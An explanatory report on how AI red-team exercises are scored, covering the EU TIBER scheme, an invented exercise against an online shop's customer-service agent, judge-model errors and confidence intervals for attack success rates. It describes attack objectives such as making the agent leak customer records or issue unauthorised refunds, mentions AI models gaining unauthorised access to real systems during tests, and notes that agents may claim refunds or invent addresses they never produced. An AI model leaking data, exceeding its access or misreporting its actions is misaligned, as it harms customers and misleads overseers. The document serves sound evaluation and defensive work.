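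The team also imitates people who mean no harm. In one case study, testers posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. The team is working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for such tests. An attack success rate would mean little here because these tests don't simulate an attack.

Microsoft's paper describes five cases in some detail but doesn't give success rates, how many objectives the operations had, or how many the testers failed to reach. The team picked the cases to illustrate its lessons, so they show how AI products fail, but not how often.

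OpenAI has published less about its own exercise. It announced in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) that SpecterOps was running simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production environments to find weaknesses and improve detection and response. This comes close to a full-scope exercise, and it covers the infrastructure that model tests leave out. OpenAI did not publish the objectives, the rules or the results. It called the assessments continuous, so there may also be no fixed end at which to count the objectives reached. The following April, SpecterOps (2026) named OpenAI among the organisations where it had worked with red teams and defenders, again without details.

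Developers publish much more about their models and agents. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI gave 16 security researchers 40 hours to attack ChatGPT Agent, which acts on a user's behalf. OpenAI also worked with CAISI in July 2025 to find and fix security flaws in the agent. A year later, OpenAI built an automated attacker that searches the company's models for prompt injection weaknesses, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published findings on prompt injection and on the model's behaviour in realistic browsing and office environments.

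METR (2026), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for vulnerabilities in some of Anthropic's internal systems. It shared a 26-page report privately and published more detailed findings in May 2026.

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published the objectives, duration and outcomes of a full-scope exercise against its own organisation. More such exercises have probably taken place than have been made public. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to have regular independent security reviews and frequent red teaming of their network and physical access. Developers have good reason not to publish detailed reports, which could help attackers. Publishing only the number of objectives and the number reached would reveal much less,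 and outsiders need both numbers to calculate a success rate.

### An invented exercise: the online shop

No AI developer has published a complete example, so this one is invented. An online shop that sells kitchen appliances uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent answers chats and emails, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to 200 euros through an outside payment company. It relies on a folder of help documents, such as the returns policy, which the service staff keep up to date. The shop fine-tuned an open-weight model (trained it further) on past customer conversations and runs the model on rented cloud servers.

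The managers want to know what a criminal without inside help could do. They hire a four-person red team for six weeks (30 working days), half the EU minimum for banks, and set five objectives.

| Objective | What counts as reached | Likeliest layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read another customer's record | The testers show the address and order history from one of 20 dummy accounts that the control team has created. | Agent |
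| 2. Issue an unauthorised refund | The payment company accepts a refund of at least 50 euros on a dummy order that the returns policy excludes. A promise from the agent is not enough. | Agent |
| 3. Obtain the agent's payment credentials | The testers show the control team part of the secret key that gives the agent access to the payment company. | Infrastructure |
| 4. Alter the documents the agent relies on | The agent repeats to a tester a sentence that the testers have changed in a help document. | Infrastructure and staff |
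| 5. Copy the fine-tuned model | The testers copy a decoy file, with the same size and protection as the model's own, to a computer outside the shop's network. | Infrastructure |

The fifth objective needs the most careful wording because an attacker can also copy a model through distillation, which means collecting its replies and training another model to imitate them. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts distillation as successful only if the attacker gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the imitating model improves on tests of high-risk skills. The shop can't measure that in six weeks, so it counts only theft of the file.

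The rules of engagement, in brief, are as follows:

- Secrecy: three managers form the control team. The blue team and the service staff do not know about the exercise.
- Access: the testers start as ordinary customers, with the public chat and email address. If they have not got into the shop's internal systems by day 15, the control team gives them an ordinary service employee's login and records the leg-up.
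- Attempts: one chat conversation or email exchange with the agent is one attempt, and the testers have at most 200 for each objective. They log other steps, such as telephone calls to staff, separately.
- Repeats: when an input succeeds, the testers send it 20 more times in new conversations and record those results separately.
- Version: the shop freezes the model, its instructions, its filters and its permissions for all 30 days. It makes only urgent repairs and logs the date of each.
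- Limits: the testers may not threaten or bribe anyone, interrupt the service, or attack the payment company's or cloud provider's own systems. They may not use the secret key, and in the help documents they may change only one harmless sentence that the control team has marked. Refunds may not exceed 2,000 euros in total.
- AI tools: the testers may use AI agents to attack, but only from a separate network that can reach nothing except the systems in scope.
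- Stopping: the testers stop at once if they see a real customer's data, and the control team's lead can halt the exercise at any time.

The rule on AI tools responds to recent accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a set-up error in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access.

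Some of the limits also prevent testers from using success on one objective to reach another. A thief with the secret key would use it to issue refunds, and one who could edit the returns policy might persuade the agent that every order qualifies. The shop's testers are not allowed to do either, so they have to find another way to the refund. This makes them less likely than a real attacker to reach the second objective, but each objective tests for a different weakness.

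The limit of 200 attempts will probably matter most for the customer record and the refund, where the obvious route is to talk to the agent. The testers may well copy the decoy file through a stolen cloud account without messaging the agent, and the log would then contain a success with no attempts.

The shop sets no objective for offensive or dangerous replies, which it tests for separately with prepared questions. The control team can therefore check all five results without outside experts.

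## How is success or failure recorded for each objective?

Under the EU scheme, the testers list the flags they reached and the flags they missed, and explain how each result came about. The blue team then writes its own account of the attack. The scheme doesn't require an attack success rate, so anyone who wants one has to work it out from these documents.

### The testers' account and the defenders' account

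Once the active phase is over, the control team's lead tells the blue team that there has been a test. The testers then have four weeks to deliver a report. The European Commission requires it to cover at least:

- the flags reached and not reached
- the attack paths and techniques that worked, and those that failed
- any departures from the test plan
- any leg-ups, meaning help that the control team gave
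- whatever the testers know of the blue team's efforts to reconstruct the attack and limit its effects
- the weaknesses found, the causes of the successful attacks and the recommended repairs

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) asks testers to describe each scenario from beginning to end, where relevant by the stages of getting in, moving through and getting out, so that a reader can see how close they came to a flag they missed. Testers also state how much skill an attacker would have needed. For example, testers imitating a foreign intelligence service may find that a moderately skilled hacker with existing tools would have succeeded. This shows when one flag was much easier to reach than another, even though both count as reached.

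The testers also estimate what they could have done with more time and money. This estimate is useful to the firm, but it is a forecast, so a missed flag should still be recorded as missed.

The blue team has ten weeks from the end of the active phase to write its own report. For each step the testers describe, it lists what it detected and the matching log entries. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the report should also state which control raised the alarm, whether it stopped the testers automatically or a person had to step in, and to whom the staff reported the incident. For the steps it missed, the blue team searches its logs and explains why nobody reacted, for example because the system was not yet connected to the monitoring or no rule existed for that kind of event.

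A record that staff created at the time, such as an incident ticket opened on the day of the intrusion, is better evidence of detection than a trace in a log. The blue team has the testers' timeline when it writes its report, so it knows where to look and will probably find traces that it overlooked during the attack.

The blue team may accept, supplement or reject the testers' findings, but it must justify any rejection and discuss it with the testers. The two teams do this in the replay, a joint session held within ten weeks of the end of the active phase, in which they go through the attack again. This lets the blue team check the testers' claims.

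Finally, the firm summarises the test for the authority. The summary must include the captured and missed flags, the leg-ups, the blue team's detections and any period when the two sides worked together openly. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) adds the controls that the testers could not get around. The certificate that the firm receives at the end gives the dates, the functions tested and the number of days but none of these details, so a firm could hold one even if the testers captured every flag.

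### What proves that an objective was reached

The ECB requires testers to support their report with clear evidence, such as screenshots and log files with time stamps. The blue team can use the time stamps to match each step with its own logs. Evidence is stronger when it comes from a system the testers do not control. For a false payment at the insurer, that evidence would be the bank's confirmation.

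An AI agent's own words are poor evidence that an objective has been met. An agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way without having contacted the payment company. It may invent a plausible address when a tester asks for another customer's details. The online shop avoids both problems by counting a refund only when the payment company accepts it and by using dummy accounts.

The parties also have to agree in advance on what counts as success. According to the ECB, in the EU scheme the control team, the testers, the intelligence provider and the test manager settle the final flags before the testers write their attack plan. After the attack, the testers would like credit for coming close, while the firm's managers may prefer a strict reading.

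One jailbreak study used a loose criterion for success. It put together 160 supposedly harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the model complied. In its category for political activities, it reported success rates above 80% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the usage policy that OpenAI probably had at the time. They found that complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request and clearly not for two, while the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, so the model could answer "yes" without writing any.

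A criterion can be precise enough for any two judges to agree on the result and still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the hypothetical example of defining an undesirable reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus".

### What a yes or no leaves out

In 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked a large operator of critical infrastructure at the operator's request. Over three months, its testers tried to reach two specialised servers that the operator considered sensitive, but reached neither (CISA, 2023).

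The testers came close to reaching both target servers. Tailored emails to seven employees gave them access to two computers, and a further round of emails gave them a lasting foothold. They then moved through several of the organisation's sites and took full control of three workstations connected to the servers. They found a route to one server that CISA calls seemingly viable, but the first phase of the exercise ended before they could use it. At the other server, a login prompt that required a second proof of identity stopped them, and they ran out of time before they could try a way around it. An earlier attempt to log in to that server had failed for reasons the testers never discovered.

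The results would list both objectives as "not reached", for a per-objective rate of 0%. But the organisation gave no sign of noticing the intruders during this phase. In a second phase, the testers tried to provoke a reaction with 13 conspicuous actions, such as creating new administrator accounts and sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. Ten drew no response. In the other three cases, the defenders isolated a computer, antivirus software deleted a file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. The organisation had resisted the attack on its most sensitive servers but would probably not have known it was under attack.

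The organization's defences deserve some credit for the missed server. CISA found no easily exploitable weakness in more than three million internet addresses, and it could not crack the password of any of the 610 service accounts it obtained. Such defences slow an attacker, which can decide the result of a test of fixed length. The advisory does not show how many more weeks the testers would have needed, so it is unclear how much the delay improved security.

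The score also depended heavily on the wording of the objective. If the organisation had asked for control of a workstation connected to each server, the same attack would have scored two out of two.

A record that gives only "yes" or "no" can therefore combine results with quite different meanings. At least four need a separate entry:

| What happened | Evidence about the defences |
|---|---|
| The testers reached the objective with help. | The later defences failed. Some earlier defence may have held. |
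| Defenders noticed the attack and stopped it. | The organisation can detect and contain this attack, at least on the day of the test. |
| Time ran out. | The defences held for the time available. They may or may not have held for longer. |
| The testers never tried. | None. |

The CISA case adds a fifth possibility, in which a technical control blocks the testers without anyone noticing them. This is evidence of resistance but not of detection.

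EU firms may list flags that testers never attack, so a summary should separate these from flags that testers tried and failed to reach.

### How the EU design raises the count

CISA's testers ran out of time on both servers. The EU scheme's twelve-week minimum and leg-ups are meant to prevent this. The ECB also recommends a detailed timetable, partly because it improves the testers' chance of capturing all the flags.

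Under these rules, the control team might have given CISA's testers enough information or access to reach the first server. It would have had fewer ways to help them reach the second because of the ban on switching off security controls. The number of recorded successes could therefore have risen from zero to one, or perhaps two, without any change in the organisation's security.

The number of flags reached in an EU test depends partly on the rules. A fair record would report separately how far the testers got towards each flag without help and with help.

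mnemonic gives each leg-up a code that ties it to a single scenario, and records its reason, its type and what it compensates for, such as time that a real attacker would have had. The record also includes a condition that the testers must meet before they receive the leg-up. A control team once installed an access point for mnemonic's testers, and the conditions included two weeks of failed attempts from outside. This entry shows that the outer defences held for at least two weeks, which "reached" alone would not show.

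After the active phase, the firm must also hold a joint exercise with the blue team and the testers. They may use it to return to scenarios that the testers could not complete earlier. The control team should not count any flags the testers reach in this exercise, because the defenders are helping them.

### When a judge has to decide

When the objective is to get forbidden help from an AI model, a judge has to decide whether each reply counts as a success. In a test with thousands of attempts, the judge is usually another model or a rule that searches for certain phrases, because people would take too long to review every reply.

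Some judges give a graded score, and the researchers then choose a cut-off to turn it into success or failure. Suppose a judge scores 100 replies from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and gives 60 replies a 1, 15 a 2, 10 a 3, 9 a 4 and 6 a 5. The attack success rate is 6% if only a 5 counts, 15% if a 4 is enough, and 25% if a 3 is enough. Researchers who choose the cut-off after seeing the scores could therefore pick the rate they prefer.

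Judges also make mistakes, and two numbers describe how often. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. A lower cut-off usually raises both, since the judge misses fewer successes but raises more false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a test will report on average:

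Expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The first product is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is the failures that it adds by mistake.

They apply this to two systems, A and B, that are equally easy to attack. Half of all attacks succeed against each, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the test reports a success rate of 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. For these figures to hold, the judge must have a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on system A's replies, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on system B's. With 1,000 attacks on each, the calculation looks like this:

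| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeed | 500 | 500 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 0.76 × 500 = 380 | 0.90 × 500 = 450 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 0.16 × 500 = 80 | 0.30 × 500 = 150 |
| Successes reported | 460 | 600 |
| Correct verdicts | 380 + 420 = 800 | 450 + 350 = 800 |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system, but on A it mostly records successful attacks as failures, and on B it mostly records failed attacks as successes. A buyer would conclude that A is safer, although the two are equally safe. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

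Similar errors turn up in real tests. One group of researchers found that their judges often mistook the distinctive way Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, responded safely for a harmful reply, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another group's judge flagged replies that contained only an end-of-text marker. In a third case, changing the judge reversed which of two models had the higher attack success rate. One attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a simple rule, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

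False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare, as they are against a well-defended system. If only 1% of attacks on system B succeeded, the same judge would produce a success rate of about 31%, and nearly all of the recorded successes would be false.

A judge model's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, and the testers make 50 attempts at an objective without ever succeeding. If the errors are independent, there is about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) that the judge reports at least one success and the objective is wrongly recorded as reached. A control team can prevent this by having a person check every success the judge reports, which takes far less work than reading all the replies. To find missed successes, the team also needs to read a sample of the replies the judge rejected.

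### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If the two error rates are known, simple algebra gives an estimate of the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that amounts to:

True rate = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, so the apparent difference between them disappears.

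*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) starts from the same equation and concludes that the uncorrected rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. An imperfect judge's two kinds of mistake can cancel out, as they would on system A at a true rate of 40%, but researchers cannot count on that because they don't know the true rate.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of TPR and FPR, which researchers get by having people label a sample of replies and comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts. If the judge barely distinguishes successes from failures, TPR and FPR are close together, and the formula divides by the small difference between them. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, for example, it multiplies any error in the reported rate by ten.

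Estimates of how often a judge is wrong may also stop being valid when researchers use it on something new. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with human labels on a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies from different combinations of attack and model. Judges that had done well on ordinary material could do badly on replies to attacks, partly because attacks can produce garbled text. The size of the effect depended on the combination of attack and model. This is a serious difficulty for red teaming because testers keep inventing new attacks, and each one may change how often the judge is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting the judge's performance separately for each target system and, where it matters, for each attack method. That requires more human labelling, so using a model judge saves less work.

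Another way to limit the effect of judge errors is to use mechanical checks wherever possible. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents keep to the agreed limits of an engagement, combines such checks with a model judge that flags too many runs. In an invented example with 100 runs, the mechanical checks might prove 10 violations, and the judge might flag 27 of the remaining 90. The benchmark would report a lower bound of 10% and a combined rate of 37%. If the judge had a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, the corrected rate would be about 23%. *ScopeBench* presents the first two figures as its main results and the corrected rate as a supplementary check, because the judge's error rates come from a small pilot audit.

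Human judgment is the usual reference standard, but people disagree about what counts as hate speech or a stereotype. A judge's accuracy on such objectives has no clear meaning until someone chooses a definition, so the written definition matters at least as much as whether the judge is a person or a model.

### The online shop's record

Suppose that the online shop's 30-day exercise ended like this:

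| Objective | Result | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read another customer's record | Reached without help on day 4 | The agent disclosed the details of a dummy customer. | The address and order history match the dummy account. |
| 2. Issue an unauthorised refund | Reached without help on day 11 | The agent refunded a dummy order that the returns policy excludes. | The payment company confirms the refund. |
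| 3. Obtain the agent's payment credentials | Reached with help on day 19 | The testers had not got into the internal systems by day 15, so the control team gave them an employee's login. They found the secret key four days later. | The part of the key that the testers show matches the original. |
| 4. Alter the documents the agent relies on | Stopped by defenders on day 22 | The blue team noticed that the employee's account was trying to change permissions on the help documents, and locked it. | The blue team opened an incident ticket that day. The marked sentence is unchanged. |
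| 5. Copy the fine-tuned model | Unfinished on day 30 | The testers began on day 25 and were still looking for a way to the decoy file when time ran out. | The testers' log ends without a copy of the file. |

The per-objective rate would be three out of five, but the entries also show where the shop is vulnerable. An outsider could make the agent leak a record and pay a refund without getting into the shop's network. The secret key was much safer from outsiders than from anyone with an ordinary employee's login. The managers should therefore look first at the agent's permissions and at what service staff can open.

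The fourth entry needs information from the blue team. If its logs showed that the same account had opened the file with the secret key on day 19 without triggering an alarm, the shop's monitoring would have caught the testers only on their second target. The blue team would then have missed one attack and stopped another within four days.

The managers can learn little from the fifth entry. The testers spent six of their 30 days on the model, and the managers could check the testers' log to see whether they had met a strong defence or had barely started. The control team has enough evidence to write "unfinished" in the table, but not "protected", even though the file never left the network.

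If the control team had instead unlocked the account on day 22 and the testers had then changed the sentence in the help document, the entry would have to record both the blue team's success and the release.

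## How is the rate calculated, and how precise is it?

At the online shop, the testers reached two objectives on their own and a third with help. The blue team stopped them on the fourth, and they ran out of time on the fifth. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of objectives, but someone first has to decide which results count as successes and which objectives to include.

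### One exercise, several rates

| Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | How many objectives did the testers reach under the rules of this exercise, including the help? |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | How many did they reach without help? |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | Leaving out the unfinished objective, how many did they reach without help? |

The 60% rate describes an attacker who eventually gets an employee's login. The managers wanted to know what a criminal without inside help could do, and the 40% rate is closer to that. But it may understate what an outsider could achieve in 30 days. For the three objectives inside the shop's network, it covers only the first 15 days, after which the control team gave the testers the login. Nobody knows whether they would have got in without it by day 30.

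One reason to drop the unfinished objective is that six days of work on the fine-tuned model produced hardly any evidence about its protection. However, the time limit was part of the test, and good defences often work by slowing attackers down, which is a reason to keep it. A firm that dropped every objective on which time ran out would be left mainly with the quick results. At the infrastructure operator that CISA attacked in 2022, time ran out on both servers, so this rule would leave no objectives from which to calculate a rate.

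### Errors, repeats and the Llama Scout test

Automated tests of AI models can run thousands of attacks, and the success rate depends on whether those that end in errors are counted. Palo Alto Networks' commercial testing tool counts only attacks that produce a valid response, according to its documentation, *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*. If 80 of 1,000 attacks succeeded and 200 ended in errors, the tool would report 10% (80 of 800), not 8%. The higher figure is fairer if the errors came from a faulty connection. But if a security filter cut the connection, the rate leaves out 200 attacks that the filter stopped.

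The same tool sends each prompt several times because a model's replies vary. It then reports the share of prompts that worked at least once, which is a success rate within *K* attempts, not a per-attempt rate.

Some researchers calculate the rate in more than one way. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, a 2026 study of how the presentation of an attack affects AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan in 229 of 3,240 runs. The study reports separate results with those runs excluded, counted as failed attacks, and counted as successful attacks. Those runs are 7% of the total, so the last two rules can give rates 7 percentage points apart. The share of runs without a usable plan also differed between test conditions (4.1% in one and 5.9% in another, for example), so using a single rule could create a difference between conditions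 that the attacks did not cause.

A published rate can also be ambiguous when each prompt is run several times. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines a developer's report that attacks succeeded on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. The developer scored five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted successes by prompt. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters to them, but the report does not give the number of responses in which an attack succeeded. If one such response was enough to count a prompt as a success, there were between 4 and 20 of them, and the rate per response was between 0.2% and 1.2%.

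The test of Meta's Llama Scout model, with its 674 attacks, shows how far the choice of numerator can move a rate. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, report an attack success rate of about 85%. The agent pursued 68 goals, such as obtaining harmful content, so it ran about ten attacks per goal. Each attack was itself a search, with an average of 11 or 12 trials. The paper's own counts support several rates:

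| What counts as a success | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 573 "findings" | 674 attacks | 85% |
| 421 full or partial jailbreaks | 674 attacks | 62% |
| 401 full jailbreaks | 674 attacks | 59.5% |
| At least 401 successful trials | 7,727 trials | At least 5.2% |

The tool had classified the other 253 attacks as refusals. It apparently also listed 152 of them as low-severity findings, since there were 421 findings of medium severity or above, the same as the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined. The 85% therefore seems to include many attacks that the model refused. The paper's results summary does not give the equivalent of a per-objective rate, which would be the share of the 68 goals that at least one attack achieved.

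The model that wrote the attacks also judged the replies, so even the 401 jailbreaks may include errors. Dheekonda and colleagues' platform recalculates the rates when a person corrects a verdict. Help Net Security adds that a result on a mid-size open model from April 2025 is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

### The interval around 3 of 5

Suppose the shop settles on 3 of 5 objectives. The same testers might have reached two or four in another month, depending on luck. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with the result.

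For a small count, the limits come directly from the probabilities of the possible results. If the underlying rate were 15%, testers would reach three or more of five objectives only about 2.5% of the time, so 15% is the lower limit. The upper limit is 95% because at that rate they would reach three or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. The same calculation gives the other intervals below.

| Result | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
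|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 7% to 93% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

A result of 3 of 5 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about one in seven to nearly 100%. The choice between 60%, 40% and 50% greatly affects what the rate means, but the differences between them are small compared with the width of any of the three intervals. Even if the testers had reached all five objectives, the lower limit of the interval would be only 48%.

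Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many objectives, and no red team could seriously pursue 100 objectives in 30 days. An attempt on an AI agent takes much less effort than a red team objective.

A modest number of repeats, as under the shop's rule, can give a rough estimate of how often a successful input works. Suppose the input that obtained the refund worked in 5 of the 20 repeats. Its rate is then 25%, with an interval of 9% to 49%. The calculation should exclude the first success on day 11. The testers repeated the input only because it had worked, so including that success would raise the rate to 6 of 21, or 29%.

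### When no attempt succeeds

A rate of 0% also has an interval. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still compatible with *n* failures, at the 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers have long used the formula, which they call the rule of three, to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, recommends it for samples of more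 than 30. For the five objectives of a typical exercise, the rule gives a limit of 60%, while the exact calculation gives 45%.

The guide also warns that finding no side effects does not prove that a drug has none, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same applies when a red team finds no successful attacks. The rule assumes that the next attempts will resemble the ones already made, so 300 failures by an unskilled attacker give an upper limit on the success rate only for similarly unskilled attacks.

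Suppose an AI agent resists every attack in 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all 720 runs are independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. But the ten runs of a scenario use the same attack in the same setting. If the agent would respond the same way every time, the test provides only 72 independent results, and the limit is 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%.

### How much do repeated runs add?

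In most tests the truth lies somewhere between those two extremes. Survey statisticians use a correction called the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies to tests of AI models:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Effective number of runs = actual number of runs ÷ design effect

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes of those runs are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. The design effect is 1 when *ρ* = 0, so every run counts as an independent observation. It rises to *m* when *ρ* = 1, so the effective sample size is the number of scenarios.

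*ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that do office work, found a *ρ* of 0.48 between repeated trials of one task in a pilot. If repeated trials in the 720 runs were equally correlated, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.48 = 5.3, the effective number of runs about 135, and the upper limit about 2.2%. These figures are rough, because the design effect is an approximation and *ρ* comes from a different test. *ρ* can't be estimated from a test without any successes, because every run ended the same way.

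When a test has some successes, researchers can calculate an interval without choosing a *ρ*. They draw whole scenarios at random from the test, with replacement, calculate the rate for that draw, and repeat this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of those rates. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests AI assistants against attackers who adapt during a conversation, has 17 families of scenarios with nine versions each. Treating the versions as independent gave an interval of about 7 to 8 percentage points on either side of a single assistant's rate, and drawing whole families widened this to about 18 points. By that measure, the roughly 150 versions provided about as much information as 27 independent ones.

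Dependence isn't always this strong. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested whether one failure by an agent made the next more likely. The largest design effect across 19 combinations of agent and test condition was 1.15, which makes an interval that ignores this dependence only about 7% too narrow. However, that study looked at missions in the order the agents carried them out, while the other two looked at repeated or closely related versions of one task, and a test can pass the check on order even if it contains many near-copies.

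For Llama Scout, the interval around the 85% rate would be about 3 points on either side if all 674 attacks were independent, and 8 or 9 points if all attacks on the same goal had the same outcome. Neither interval includes the 59.5% rate from counting only full jailbreaks, because the intervals reflect only chance variation, not a different definition of success.

### Objectives in one exercise

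The interval for 3 of 5 is calculated as if the objectives were independent and equally likely to be reached. But at the shop, the employee's login, which the control team provided, gave the testers access to the secret key and then to an account from which they tried to alter the help documents. It could also have helped them look for the decoy model file. Without the login, the testers might have reached none of these three objectives.

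In an extreme case, all five of an organisation's objectives are behind one login page, and a red team that gets past the page reaches all of them. If the team has a 60% chance of getting past, the success rate will average 60% over many exercises, but each exercise will achieve either none of the objectives or all five. The design effect is then 5, so the five objectives amount to one observation. If *ρ* were 0.5, they would amount to fewer than two observations. The exact interval of 15% to 95% is therefore probably too narrow for a real exercise.

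The dependence can also help the defenders. If the blue team notices the testers while they are pursuing one objective and removes them from the network, it will probably stop the attacks on the others too. A single alert employee could therefore reduce the result from 4 of 5 objectives achieved to 1 of 5.

A more basic problem is that the objectives aren't chosen at random. The shop's managers chose the five that worried them most, and banks in the EU scheme start from their critical functions. An interval describes what would happen if someone drew more objectives from the same pool, but here there is no pool. The result can't be extended to objectives the managers left out, which may be easier or harder to reach.

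NIST made a related distinction for AI benchmarks in a February 2026 publication. As summarised by ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business, "benchmark accuracy" is a system's performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The shop's managers can reasonably ask for the first kind of figure, since these are the five objectives they care about. There's then no uncertainty about which objectives to include, but the managers still have to allow for luck on the day, the skill of these testers and the order in which the testers worked. Only a second exercise could show how much these factors matter, and the shop will have changed by then.

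### From one attempt to many

The formula for repeated tries at one input also links a per-attempt rate to a per-objective rate, provided that the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all *K* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*, and so:

Chance of success within *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The rule of three comes from the same formula, so a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success to rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance above 1% per attempt.

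Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much a single attempt can miss. They sent 50 harmful requests, undisguised, to Llama 2, an old Meta model. On one try per request, none of their three automatic judges recorded a success. They then sent each request 100 times at the software's default settings. A judge model that assessed whether the replies were specific and convincing counted 50% of the requests as successful, and a rule that only looked for phrases of refusal counted 100%. One researcher's informal check put the share at about 42%. The two results are consistent, because zero successes in 50 tries is compatible with a success rate of up to 6% per try. Part of the rise may still be false, since a judge's errors accumulate over 100 tries.

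Putting the average *p* into the formula always gives a result that is too high when *p* differs between objectives, even if the average is known exactly. Take ten objectives with an average *p* of 1%. If every objective has a *p* of 1%, an attacker with 100 attempts at each will reach 63% of them on average. If one objective has a *p* of 10% and the other nine are impossible, the attacker will reach only the one, or 10%. The result is lower because extra attempts are wasted on an objective that the attacker has already reached or can never reach.

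Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread when they tested 100 harmful requests on two versions of Llama 2 and varied the settings that control how random the replies are. The average success rate of a single try stayed at about 20% over most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the replies became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, and even a small chance per try adds up over 49 tries.

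Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that estimating *p* separately for each request, applying the formula to each and averaging the results gives a rate that is too low instead of too high. They tried each of 159 harmful requests 100 times and predicted the success rate within 1,000 tries, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The predictions missed the true rate by 12 percentage points on average, and were never too high. The error arises because the method treats a request that fails in all of the first 100 tries as one that will never work. A request that works once in 500 tries on average has an 82% chance of failing in all of the first 100, but an 86% chance of working at least once in 1,000.

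Feng and colleagues instead estimated how the chances are spread over all the requests, using a flexible curve called a beta distribution. This allows a request that has failed 100 times to have a small chance left. For large numbers of tries, their model gives approximately:

Success within *N* tries ≈ 1 − *C* × *N*^(−*α*)

The constants *C* and *α* come from the first 100 tries. The model's predictions, corrected with the success rate observed at 100 tries, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average.

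Under the simple formula with *p* = 1%, every 69 further tries halve the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. Under the spread model with *α* = 0.5, each halving requires four times as many total tries, because the easy requests succeed early and the attacker is left with the hard ones. The estimates of *C* and *α* hold only for the attack, model, judge and set of requests that produced them.

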